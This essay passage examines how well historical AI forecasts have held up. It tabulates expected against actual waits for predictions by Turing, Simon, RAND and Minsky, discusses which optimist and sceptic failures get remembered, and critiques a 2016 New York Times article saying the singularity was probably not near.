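Perhaps computers have kept improving, and most forecasters expected the results too soon. We can distinguish this from the other explanations by checking whether the missed events happened later. If forecasters had noticed a real trend, the events should keep happening late, whereas there would be no particular reason for this if they had only been expressing a hope, raising money or repeating a story.

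| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Actual wait divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a machine often passes for human in five minutes | 50 years | 64 or 75 years | 1.3 or 1.5 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| RAND panel, 1964: a machine scores above 150 on an IQ test | 26 years | About 60 years | About 2.3 |
| Minsky, 1967: machines can do nearly everything the intellect can | 25 to 30 years | About 59 years, on a generous reading | About 2 |

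The experts in the RAND study had similar reasons to be hopeful about a Moon base, fusion power and people on Mars, but none of those forecasts had come true by 2026. The forecasts about computers did better than other grand forecasts from the same period, which is hard to explain by hope or money alone.

The table is biased because it includes only events that have happened. Brown and Michael also warn that people often redefine an old expectation to fit what came later, and Minsky's forecast is vague enough to allow that. The comparison covers only what machines can do, so it does not support the forecasts of mass unemployment or infinite growth. It also does not show an intelligence explosion, which would require more than a steady rise in ability.

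The trend also depends partly on the promises. Fisher and Severini suggest that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Investors who believed the promises paid for chips and researchers, which helped some of them come true. A sharp fall in investment would test how much this matters. If AI kept improving at the same rate, the trend would not depend on the promises.

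### Which failures people remember

Writers on the history of AI forecasts mostly quote the boldest failures. They still bring up a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy planned to build a "thinking machine" based on the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks, in about a year and for about $100,000. They rarely mention Claude Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that he expected few spectacular results from imitating the brain's nerve cells in the next decade or two, and was right. They also seldom quote the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work as partners for "10 or 500" years before machines could do most of the thinking alone.

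Retelling also changes the dates. Eden says Turing expected machines to match the average person by 2050, about fifty years later than the date Turing gave for a much easier test, so a forecast that has expired still looks open. Donoho puts Kurzweil's singularity at around 2030 instead of 2045, which will make the forecast look expired about fifteen years too early.

Sceptics' failures get less attention. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have. Muehlhauser found Taube's case unpersuasive even by the standards of the time, and computers now translate well. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. Donoho recalls that when a human won a challenge match in 2010, many people still expected Go to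 stay hard. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, less than 19 years after Hut's forecast.

Bryan Caplan, the economist whose forecasts Luu's review had scored at 100 per cent, bet in January 2023 that no AI would be able to get A grades on five out of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just got a D on one of them. Two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

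Some sceptics did win, such as the chess master David Levy, who bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years and collected his money in 1978. But Levy, Hut and Caplan were unusual in naming a period. A sceptic who says "not for a long time" has no deadline to miss. Even when a machine proves a sceptic wrong, journalists write about the machine, whereas an optimist's deadline gives them a reason to look back at the forecast.

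### "Probably Not in Your Lifetime"

A month after AlphaGo's victory, *The New York Times* published an article correcting the supposed misconception that computers would outstrip human abilities within many of its readers' lifetimes. In *When Is the Singularity? Probably Not in Your Lifetime*, Markoff (2016) wrote, "You won't be obsolete for a long time, if ever, most researchers say."

Markoff cited no survey, and one that began soon afterwards only partly supports him. About half of the machine-learning researchers who answered thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, while about three in ten thought it likely. But the respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2061. An American aged 60 in 2016 could expect to live until about 2039, but one aged 30 could expect to live until about 2066, so for the younger reader Markoff's "probably not" was more confident than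 the researchers' forecast.

His reasons have not held up well. He wrote that scientists had no good model of human intelligence for computers to simulate. They still don't, but AI has improved enormously without one. He also took the approaching end of Moore's law as evidence that there would be "no quick path to thinking machines". Chip-makers did find it harder to shrink transistors, but companies bought far more chips and researchers found better algorithms. His third reason was the field's history of overpromising. As an example, he stated as fact that McCarthy had promised his Pentagon funders human-level AI within a decade, but the evidence that McCarthy made this promise is weak.

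The forecast can be right even when people make it for bad reasons. In 2026 people still choose the direction of AI research and do many jobs that machines cannot, so computers have not surpassed human abilities in general. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier and called a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that happens, the headline will be much harder to defend. If progress stalls, the headline could still be right, but its younger readers won't know until the 2060s or later.
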